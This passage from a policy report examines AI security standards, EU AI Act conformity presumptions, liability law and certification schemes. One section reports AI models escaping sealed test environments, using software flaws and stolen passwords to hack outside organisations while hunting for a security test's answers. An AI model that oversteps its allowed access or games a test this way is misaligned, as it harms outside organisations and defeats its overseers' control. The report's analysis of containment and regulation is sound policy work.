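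Procurement rules can reach companies that the law does not. One large property company, for example, required Cyber Essentials Plus from all new suppliers. DSIT's breaches survey found that 41% of large businesses required some certificate from their suppliers, up from 21% a year earlier, though only 11% of businesses of all sizes did. Over the same period, the share of small businesses that said they followed Cyber Essentials rose from 5% to 12%. Large buyers may have pushed their suppliers to follow it, but the survey cannot show that they did. For AI, one of the security sellers suggested writing the Code into procurement in the same way, which implies that buyers seldom do so now.

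Customers can also apply pressure without a formal rule. A small technology firm told the breaches survey's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials "purely because clients are asking for it". Kilian and colleagues found companies outside the high-risk category that planned to follow the AI Act's standards because their customers might need to comply. But customers do not always insist on security. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler bought customer-records software even after a member of staff had pointed out that it did not support a second login factor.

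Insurers have some influence over ordinary security, since 47% of British businesses have cyber insurance of some kind. One charity said cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. There is little sign yet that insurers ask about AI standards. In DSIT's survey of security sellers, this appeared only as a suggestion for the future.

Reputation matters most to companies whose business depends on trust. Established health-care and legal technology companies told Kilian and colleagues that regulation could increase confidence in their products. When KPMG Canada (2026) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a partner said the work had given the firm experience to share with clients facing the same questions. Most AI developers, unlike consultancies, can't sell that experience, so a certificate helps them only if customers know what it means and prefer sellers that have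 one.

### What gets in the way

A company that wants to comply must first choose among many documents. Kilian and colleagues counted 56 standards that the AI committees of ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and the engineers' association IEEE had published by February 2025, and another 132 in development. Some of these are the same text in two catalogues, and most are not about security, but the company has to work out which. Even some specialists who sell AI security could not tell whether the Code added anything to existing guidance or only summarised it. Sellers with customers abroad expected international standards to take precedence over the Code.

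Security requirements can also conflict with other duties. A legal technology start-up had trouble reconciling rules on keeping logs with lawyers' duty of secrecy, which differs between EU countries. The British Code also requires system operators to keep logs, so switching to it would not solve the problem.

People with the skills to apply AI security standards are scarce, even where the standards are clear. GCSCC reports that AI experts and cybersecurity experts still largely work apart, and an AI security standard needs both. HSbooster's participants listed a lack of training and inconsistent terminology among the obstacles. Hiring outside help does not fully solve this, because small security firms typically offer only one or two services for AI, most often penetration testing. Disposing of data and models is one of the Code's 13 principles, but 27% of the sellers that DSIT surveyed offered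 no help with it.

The price of standards varies widely. EN 304 223 is free, while DIN charges €149.80 for the 57-page draft prEN 18282, and ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its rules on certifiers. Kilian and colleagues give a usual range of €100 to €300 per standard, so 35 standards would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. That is small compared with €100,000 a year for staff, and a 2024 EU court ruling may make harmonised standards free to read. The price matters more to people who have not yet decided to comply. A founder has to buy prEN 18282 just to find out how much work it would involve, and a researcher has to buy it to criticise it.

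The cost of putting the measures in place varies widely. Of the AI security services in DSIT's survey, 35% were free to the client and 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. DSIT concludes from this range that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for small developers. The evidence for this is weak, because the figures come from sellers and a small developer may need one of the expensive services. To find out whether cost is a barrier, the researchers would have to ask developers that looked at the prices and bought nothing.

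Many small firms build products on a model that another company trained and that they cannot inspect, a harder problem that money alone cannot solve. At the HSbooster workshops, Rania Wazir of the consultancy leiwand.ai said that such firms lack clear guidance on what they can require from the suppliers they rely on. For example, a 12-person start-up might sell an email assistant that sends each message to a large developer's model. If a standard requires protection against data poisoning, the start-up can check its own data but not the billions of words that the developer used to train the model.

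The AI Act can put the start-up in this position by law. Kilian and colleagues explain that a company that uses a general-purpose model in a high-risk system may become the provider and have to meet the high-risk standards. The start-up could try to pass some duties to the model's developer by contract, but a customer that spends €2,000 a month has little power to change a large company's terms. A standard could help by assigning each duty to whoever can carry it out, as the British Code partly does with its separate roles for developers and system operators. This works only if the developer also follows the standard and shares the results.

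### Weak incentives or doubts about the standards

Uptake of a standard may be low because companies have too little reason to pay for it, even though they would benefit from it, or because they have looked at it and do not think it would help. Procurement rules and laws can correct weak incentives, but if the standard is poor, requiring it makes companies pay for measures that do little.

There is evidence for both explanations. The AI security sellers most often said interest was weak because clients gave security a low priority, underestimated the danger or thought their existing measures were enough. This supports the first explanation, but sellers will naturally think that clients who don't buy have underestimated the danger, and some of those clients may have judged their risks correctly.

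Other organisations had specific doubts or practical obstacles. A few AI security sellers said that the Code did not go far enough to shape advanced work, or that they already followed other guidance, such as OWASP's. A manufacturer could not get Cyber Essentials because its machines ran on old software. An education charity had never found Cyber Essentials "very useful", but was considering the Plus certificate because insurers increasingly asked for it. If it gets the certificate, it will count as an adopter in surveys even though its opinion of the standard has not changed.

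Certification rates can understate how well businesses are protected. In the breaches survey, 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 5% said they followed the scheme. Many may have seen no need for a certificate. Others may not have known about the scheme, since only 17% of businesses recognised its name more than a decade after its launch. Lack of awareness is even more likely to explain low uptake of AI security standards, which are much newer.

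Weak incentives and ignorance probably hold back ordinary businesses that use AI more than considered doubts about the standards' usefulness do. In the breaches survey, 31% of those using or considering AI had no plans for any security practices to manage its risks. Doubts about usefulness probably matter more among specialists, who know the standards and can compare them with their own methods. Surveys could separate these explanations by asking companies without a certificate which of the standard's measures they already have, whether they have read it, and what they would change if a large customer demanded it.

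## What following a standard achieves in law

A supplier that adopts a standard because a large customer demands it gains a contract. In the EU, following the standard can also help a supplier of high-risk AI, because the regulator may then have to prove that the product breaks the law. It helps much less when an injured person sues, and it may be irrelevant to a model still in the laboratory.

### From a duty to a presumption

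Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The provider of the tunnel cameras cannot tell from these requirements how many stickers its classifier has to resist.

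The EU leaves the law vague on purpose. Since 1985 its product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the Ombudsman. A voluntary standard acquires legal force in four steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023, before legislators had adopted the Act, and an amended one in 2025.
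2. CEN and CENELEC write the standard, with an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the Act.
3. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.
4. From then on, the law presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. This matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose an inspector and the tunnel's provider each have a credible expert, and the experts disagree about whether the cameras are resilient enough. Under the presumption, the inspector has failed to show that the provider does not comply, whereas otherwise the provider would have failed to show that it does.

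The provider may instead protect the cameras in its own way, but it must then persuade the authority without the presumption's help.

### How an authority can rebut the presumption

The simplest way is to show that the provider did not follow the standard. For example, an inspector might find 500 sticker tests reported in the provider's file but only 40 in the logs.

An authority can also show that the fault lies outside what the standard covers. The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the copy of *Article 40* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The draft prEN 18282 leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other texts, so it would not help a provider if an intruder used a stolen password to take over its cameras.

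Showing that the standard itself is too weak is harder, but the Act allows for it. Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible causes of non-compliance. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. Withdrawal would end the presumption of conformity for every provider that relied on the standard.

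Article 82 lets authorities order measures even against a system that meets the Act's requirements, if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The presumption therefore protects a provider better against a fine than against an order to fix the product. For a large company, the fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Which standards have this effect

The Commission requested prEN 18282 for this purpose, and the draft has the necessary annex. CEN-CENELEC states in the introduction that the document is meant to support Article 15(5). The scope closely follows the article's wording, including its list of attacks.

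Following EN 304 223 does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Estonian standards catalogue lists "None" under directives and regulations in its entry for ETSI's text. The Commission addressed its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI, and the British officials who wanted the text to align with the Act could not give it legal effect by themselves. EN 304 223 is easy to confuse with the CEN and CENELEC standard on AI security because both names start with "EN". A provider can still show an inspector its work under EN 304 223 as evidence, but the inspector does not have to presume that the provider complies with the Act.

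ISO/IEC 42001 does not qualify either. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for meeting the Act's separate requirement for a quality-management system, because "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and their management systems have different aims.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission adopts its first request, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| 2025 | The Commission adopts a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
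| 7 May 2026 | The enquiry on prEN 18282 opens |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment that postpones the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of prEN 18282 as a standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI built into products |

The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the deadlines for the requests. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives both new dates for the duties. The later date covers AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, so the tunnel's provider would probably have to comply by the earlier date, December 2027.

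If countries had 12 weeks to vote on prEN 18282, as they did for the quality-management standard, the enquiry ended around 30 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced whether the draft passed. Even if the standard is published in January, it will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. The same applies to EN 18286, the quality-management standard published in October. The Commission's review therefore has to fit into the 11 months between publication in January and the start of the duties, and a provider that starts work in January cannot be sure that the Commission will accept the text.

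EU legislators have already changed the law, partly because the standards were late. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, although companies could in theory have complied without any standard. According to its preamble, delays to the standards and to national supervision made compliance a heavier burden than expected.

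### Whether the presumption rewards paperwork or security

A provider gains the presumption by following the standard's text and does not have to show that the text keeps attackers out. Suppose a standard requires providers to set their own limit on successful attacks and justify it in writing. The tunnel's provider decides to accept 5 successful stickers in 100, and its testers get 4 past the cameras. The system conforms, so the law presumes that it is resilient. An inspector who also gets 4 stickers past the cameras has only confirmed the provider's result. To rebut the presumption, the inspector would have to argue that 5% is not "appropriate" for a tunnel that carries petrol tankers, which is a judgement about acceptable risk that more tests cannot settle.

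prEN 18282 may work in this way, because its acceptance criteria take up less than a page and it lets providers justify alternative measures in their documentation.

Supporters of the presumption can point to the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A standard that consisted mostly of policies and staff training should fail that review. Supporters can also argue that without a common standard, every provider would write its own justification and authorities in 27 countries would judge it separately. There would be at least as much paperwork, and the results would be harder to compare.

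The second point is a good argument for having a standard, but not for citing a weak one. The Commission has its best chance to insist on meaningful limits before it cites a standard, while a provider still has to prove that it complies. Once the Commission has cited a lenient standard, each authority has to rebut the presumption of conformity or wait for a formal objection.

### Whether private bodies may write the law

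CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and the Commission calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity". The Commission says it can check whether a standard follows the correct procedure and fits the legislation, but cannot otherwise interfere in the technical content. Critics object that this lets private experts decide what the law requires in practice.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. The Court relied on the standard's legal effects and on the Commission's role in requesting, monitoring and publishing it. The case began in Ireland, where a builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swelled and cracked the building, and the Irish courts had to consider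 a harmonised standard for such stone.

People draw opposite lessons from the ruling. Defenders of the system see it as evidence of public control, because the Commission must check the final draft, member states and the Parliament can object to it, and judges can interpret it. The Commission says it has strengthened its oversight since the ruling, and about a dozen officials took part in its February 2025 review of the AI Act drafts. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a text that is part of EU law should come from a process as open as the rule of law requires.

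Whether engineers should write a security standard depends partly on what it decides. They are well placed to say how to measure attacks on a camera, but people who answer to the public should decide how many tankers a tunnel's camera may miss. If the standard left that number out, though, the decision would go to the provider rather than back to Parliament, with even less outside scrutiny than a committee gets.

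In a second ruling, in March 2024, the Court of Justice decided that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for the standards, and it had refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court reasoned that people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

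The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law. However, this would help with prEN 18282 only once that standard is cited, long after the enquiry has closed.

In a July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory sought to extend the principle of openness to the drafting of standards. It asked for public minutes and for rules like those that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so there can be no overriding public interest in the documents behind it. The Commission treated the question as settled, but the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not taken a position on minutes and lists of participants, in a letter published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness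 and accountability* (2026).

The Commission had also told the campaign group that it did not hold the minutes or any record of the experts' employers. Yet several Commission officials attend the meetings and can open the committee's folders on an online platform that the standards bodies control. A right to see documents that the Commission holds is of limited use if its staff can read the committee's documents without the Commission holding them.

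The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with suggestions for more openness. The suggestions are not binding, so outsiders still have no right to the minutes.

### What a standard does in a lawsuit

In the builder's case, the Court of Justice held that the presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under ordinary contract law. A buyer may therefore win a claim over a product even if it complied with a harmonised standard.

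In a negligence case, the court decides whether a company took reasonable care, and following a recognised standard is good evidence that it did. It is rarely a full defence, because a judge can find that a careful company would have done more. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. By the same reasoning, a company might meet a 2025 standard and still be careless if it failed to use a cheap, effective defence that everyone in its field had learned of in 2026.

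The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not require an injured person to prove carelessness. The person must prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive covers software, including AI systems, and several of its rules concern security:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" into account.
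- Courts presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- A manufacturer cannot escape liability because the defect appeared after the sale, if the cause was a missing security update within its control.
- A manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a hacker also contributed to the damage.

Under the second rule, a breach of Article 15(5) could help a driver injured in a tunnel fire to prove a defect from December 2027, but the directive contains no presumption that a product which follows a standard is safe. Manufacturers have a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. That defence should help only when the law left them no choice, and a voluntary standard, even a harmonised one, leaves them free to do more.

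Another defence applies when scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may exclude it in some cases. The vendor of an email assistant could hardly use this defence for prompt injection, which the NCSC and many others have described in detail. A court would still have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a product whose main weakness is well known and has no complete fix.

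The directive would probably not help the assistant's customers much anyway. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. It does not cover embarrassment or a firm's loss of a contract when a message leaks, although data protection or contract law may apply.

The UK has not adopted the new directive, and its Consumer Protection Act dates from 1987, so it is unclear how far that law covers software sold without a physical product. English courts give weight to standards. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, the High Court said that compliance was not an automatic defence but could count for a great deal. No statute attaches a presumption to the British AI Code. Regulators can also fine a company that holds a certificate, as the ICO did when it fined Advanced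 over a network that its certificate did not cover.

American states have gone further for ordinary cybersecurity. A 2018 Ohio law shields businesses with suitable controls from certain claims over data breaches, which is closer to a full defence than anything in the EU directive. The law gives companies a clear reason to adopt a listed framework, such as the ISO/IEC 27000 family, but customers may have to bear the loss when a compliant company suffers a breach. The law as passed lists no standard specific to AI security.

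### Models that escape during tests

All these rules work best for products already sold or in use, but a model can do harm before then. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them, along with stolen passwords, to hack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a security test. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

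EN 304 223, like the British Code, is not designed for academics who build and test systems only for research and do not plan to deploy them. This exclusion does not apply to a company that tests a model it intends to sell. But the standard is voluntary, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to follow it.

The AI Act is binding, but its exemption is wider. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes onto the open internet is in the real world, but does not fit that definition well.

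Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told MLex (2026) that the exemption for development and testing cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to clarify its reading and says the Act would need an update if the exemption were that broad.

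The Commission has suggested more than one answer to whether the Act applies to models that have not been released. In September it told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had made a similar case for applying the Act to internal deployment. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act while a model was being tested, but could do so if the model escaped and affected the EU market.

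If internal use counts, a laboratory has duties while the model is still on its own systems. If only an escape with effects in the EU counts, two laboratories with equally weak containment could be treated differently because only one laboratory's model happened to escape and have effects there. The second reading is also harder to justify, since breaking into a company's servers is not the same as supplying it with a product. Scannell's view fits the wording of the law better and Uuk's fits its purpose better, so the outcome is hard to predict.

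MLex describes OpenAI's models as unreleased, but Faegre Drinker identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and calls only the other unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release would be much harder to apply to it.

A broad exemption would also give companies a reason to keep a model officially in testing for longer. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion, and include staying within an exemption among the strategies they classify. Academic researchers, by contrast, may be liable under the Act if they publish models alongside their papers on platforms such as Hugging Face, as *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues. With a broad exemption, a researcher who uploads a model there could have more duties than a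 company whose unreleased model breaks into a computer system.

The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the incidents, after the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could start that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has found that either company broke the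 Act.

If the Act does apply, the companies cannot rely on a presumption of conformity, because the relevant duties are those for the most powerful general-purpose models and the standards now in development are for high-risk systems. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, but following it does not shift the burden of proof. prEN 18282 would suit these incidents poorly in any case, because it covers attacks on AI systems by outsiders. Here the AI systems were the attackers, so the laboratories needed rules on containment, such as the SL5 draft's ban on outside network connections.

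## Who checks compliance and what a certificate covers

A presumption of conformity should help only providers that followed the standard, but for most stand-alone high-risk systems the AI Act leaves providers to check this themselves. The company behind the tunnel cameras would assess its own system, sign a declaration and start selling it without an outside audit. Public authorities may inspect the system later.

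Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may check their own compliance only if they have applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent assessor that an EU country has designated. If the Commission has not cited a security standard by December 2027, all these providers will need a notified body. BSI is accredited to assess such systems, but a national authority must also designate an assessor before its certificates count under the Act.

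### From the seller's word to the accredited auditor

Many buyers want an outside check even where the law does not require one.

| Step | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The seller's own staff | The seller |
| Customer's audit | The buyer or its consultants | Usually the buyer |
| Certification | An independent certifier | The seller |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | The certifier |

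Buyers largely pay for certification, because sellers recover its cost through their prices, but buyers do not choose the certifier.

UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits to BSI. It assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard on their competence, impartiality and consistency. UKAS does not examine the AI of the companies they certify.

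A firm can sell certificates without accreditation. When BSI launched a standard for AI auditors, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*. BSI sells accredited audits, so it benefits from the warning, but a buyer still needs to look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

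### What a certificate says about a product

Assessors can examine a system, its data, its design, a claim about it, an organisation or a person, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. A buyer therefore needs to know which of these a certificate covers. A management-system certificate names the organisation, the standard, the dates and the scope, meaning the activities and sites the auditor considered.

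Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door locks and readers, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the scope covers AI in the company's BioStation and BioEntry series and its BioStar platform. The auditor examined policies, lines of responsibility, risk controls and oversight. A buyer may infer that someone at Suprema is responsible for the AI in these products and has a process for handling its risks. The certificate gives no information on how often a printed photograph would fool a face reader, although a buyer who sees products named in the scope could easily think the auditor had tested them.

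Two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can also represent different amounts of work. According to BSI's slides (2026), organisations can select which of the standard's controls to apply. Each organisation records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which a buyer should ask for along with the certificate.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products. The seller writes a "security target" that specifies the product and version, the threats it should withstand and the conditions it needs. A licensed laboratory examines the product against that document, looks for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Seven assurance levels indicate how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product.

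The threats and conditions a certificate covers matter as much as its level. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate at level 4 in 2002, but the requirements behind it covered only users who were not hostile and attackers who made casual attempts. A company that connected the system to the internet faced attackers the requirements did not cover, so the certificate could be accurate and still be of little use in judging the company's main risk.

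A vendor could in principle have an email assistant evaluated in the same way. The buyer would learn more from this evaluation than from a certificate for good management, though the laboratory could still test only a sample of the possible attacks.

BSI's newer schemes also come closer to assessing the product itself. In October, Singal (2026) reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that they cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models and product risk management. A language model that scores well on performance may still be vulnerable to attack. According to a supplier listing, *BSI System Integration Service*, BSI's AI Performance service checks data quality, accuracy, fairness and robustness. Robustness tests may include some hostile inputs, but a buyer would have to see the list of tests to know.

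| Certificate | What a buyer may infer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working process for governing the AI in scope | Which controls did it leave out, and did anyone attack the product? |
| Common Criteria | A laboratory checked one version against the listed threats | Do the listed threats and conditions match ours? |
| A test of a model's performance | The tested version met the scheme's limits | Did the tests include attackers who adapt? |

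### How an assessor might check EN 304 223

Buyers who want a certificate for the European baseline standard, EN 304 223, face a further difficulty because ETSI has not yet decided how to check compliance. ETSI planned a companion document on conformity assessment, TS 104 216, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development in January 2026, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. Until it does, two assessors can check the same requirement in different ways.

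ETSI has done this before for consumer devices such as smart cameras. Its standard EN 303 645 requires each device to have its own password or let the user set one, and a second document, TS 103 701, sets out how to check this. The manufacturer first describes every way of logging in. An assessor checks whether the passwords would comply as described, then tests whether the device matches the description. Germany's federal cybersecurity office says this makes test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*.

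If ETSI used the same approach for AI, a check of the rule on permissions might go as follows:

1. The seller of the email assistant lists every permission the assistant holds and the function that needs it.
2. The assessor looks for permissions without a matching function. An assistant that only drafts replies would fail here if the list included "delete messages".
3. The assessor uses the assistant's own account to try actions that are not on the list. If one works, the list was wrong and the assistant fails.

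The requirement for "appropriate" testing is harder to turn into a check, because the companion document would have to supply the detail that the standard leaves out. If it required only a test report, almost everyone would pass. What ETSI decides to require will largely determine whether a certificate for EN 304 223 gives buyers useful evidence about prompt injection. Compliance with the consumer-device standard was easier to check because that standard dealt with elementary attacks such as guessing a password.

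### What British defence buyers said

Even a good checking method needs a competent assessor, and some experienced government buyers say they cannot tell who is competent. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a CETaS study with support from Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. In the study, "assurance" covers legality, ethics and performance as well as security.

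Because there was no certification for assurance providers, government organisations struggled to judge the quality of what they were buying, and many fell back on adapting their own processes. Good providers also could not easily prove they were good. Karner and colleagues add that accreditation bodies may lack the knowledge of defence needed to approve such firms.

In two interviews and a focus group, participants compared the safety claims of companies that sell AI to students marking their own homework. Some organisations avoid relying on these claims by checking the AI themselves. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, built a tool called Bailo that puts each model through a technical review and a policy review. Police forces, which have less in-house expertise, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory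 subcontracted a private company.

One government interviewee described an ambition for government to set the criteria and thresholds, for contractors and other outside firms to test systems against them, and for government to then validate the results, either itself or through another tester. Karner and colleagues list this as one of several options and do not recommend it over the others.

Having officials repeat a random sample of a supplier's tests could catch much careless or dishonest testing with modest effort. Suppose a supplier reports passing 300 tests but should have failed 30 of them. If officials repeat 30 of the 300 at random, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false pass, provided that the tests give the same result each time.

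Setting thresholds is the harder part, because officials would have to decide how many successful attacks to tolerate. They would also need technical staff, and the defence interviewees wanted outside testers largely because they were short of such staff. Splitting the work reduces how much expertise government needs, but government would still need some.

The study set out to find what was holding back a market, and it was funded by a centre at Imperial that works on British competitiveness. The researchers might have heard different answers if they had asked whether the market should grow. The complaint about missing certification is still credible, because both buyers and the government made it.

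### The British roadmap and its first year

DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) in September, while those interviews were under way. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market, but independent firms made up a relatively small part of it. The department considered three ways to show buyers which firms are good, as ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) explains.

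The first option is to certify or register individual professionals. This would give buyers a qualification to look for, but someone must first design the courses and examinations, and the subject is changing quickly. DSIT thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

Certifying processes, such as the way a firm tests a model's performance, would be quicker. But the cost could shut out small firms, as DSIT had seen with cybersecurity certification, and a fixed process could soon be out of date.

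UKAS could also accredit whole firms for their competence and impartiality. This comes closest to what the defence buyers lacked, but it depends on technical standards for assurance, and few of these exist yet.

DSIT started with the people who do assurance work, launching a consortium in June 2026 for an initial period of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, which is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assurance firms need. The mapping matters because developers without clear guidance may withhold information to be safe, as Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes, and an auditor who cannot see the model's documentation can check very little.

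BSI and UKAS are founding members. Both know the subject well, and both have an interest in the outcome because they earn fees from certification or accreditation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that does not sell audits, is also a member.

Funding has been slower to arrive. DSIT promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. In July the OECD policy database's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the scheme as active but named no awards. In September *One year on* (2026), an event page from the technology trade association techUK, still referred to the fund "as it opens for applications". Meanwhile, the National Physical Laboratory has set up a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways of measuring AI systems.

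According to techUK, the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A defence buyer in late 2026 therefore has little more to rely on than Karner and colleagues' interviewees had a year earlier, except that UKAS can now accredit certifiers of AI management systems. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the next steps depend on its successor.

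### Whether a certificate survives a model update

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's process, which can stay the same for every version of a model. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits from the auditor, and a new model does not cancel it. Because changes to the model don't affect the certificate, it provides little information about the model itself.

Product certificates are stricter. Under Common Criteria, a developer that makes a minor change can write an analysis of its effects and ask for the certificate to cover the new version. A major change requires another evaluation. This works for ordinary software because a programmer can often point to the lines that changed and show what they affect. Retraining can alter every weight in a model, and nobody can tell from reading the changes whether they matter for security.

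Under EU law, a notified body's certificate for a stand-alone high-risk system can last up to four years, during which a system updated monthly would go through about 48 versions. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Supporters of allowing planned changes without a new assessment say that assessing every new version would discourage updates, including those that fix vulnerabilities. If each assessment took three months, a provider might leave a known flaw in place for that long. Critics reply that a provider who plans to retrain a model still cannot know beforehand how the retrained model will behave. For example, an update that makes an email assistant better at following its owner's instructions might also make it better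 at following an attacker's.

A limit that ordinary code enforces still applies when the model changes, but the provider should repeat the attack tests before releasing the new version. A certificate could list the results for code-enforced limits separately from the attack test results, with a version number beside the latter. A small vendor that rents its model from a large developer would also need notice of each change, or it could unknowingly sell an untested version.

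### Whether auditors can be strict with paying clients

ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that a certifier's income from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality. A company that expects a strict audit from one certifier can hire a more lenient one, and the strict certifier loses the fee. In interviews by McCormack and colleagues, two practitioners mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off.

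Certifiers reply that being too lenient could hurt them more than losing a client. Their certificates are worth money only while buyers trust them, and an accreditation body can suspend a certifier that passes everyone. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certifiers from selling advice on management systems, so that they do not audit their own work. UKAS depends on fees from certifiers, but it has less reason to fear losing them because it is Britain's only national accreditation body.

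Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that these safeguards may not be enough. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Those under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

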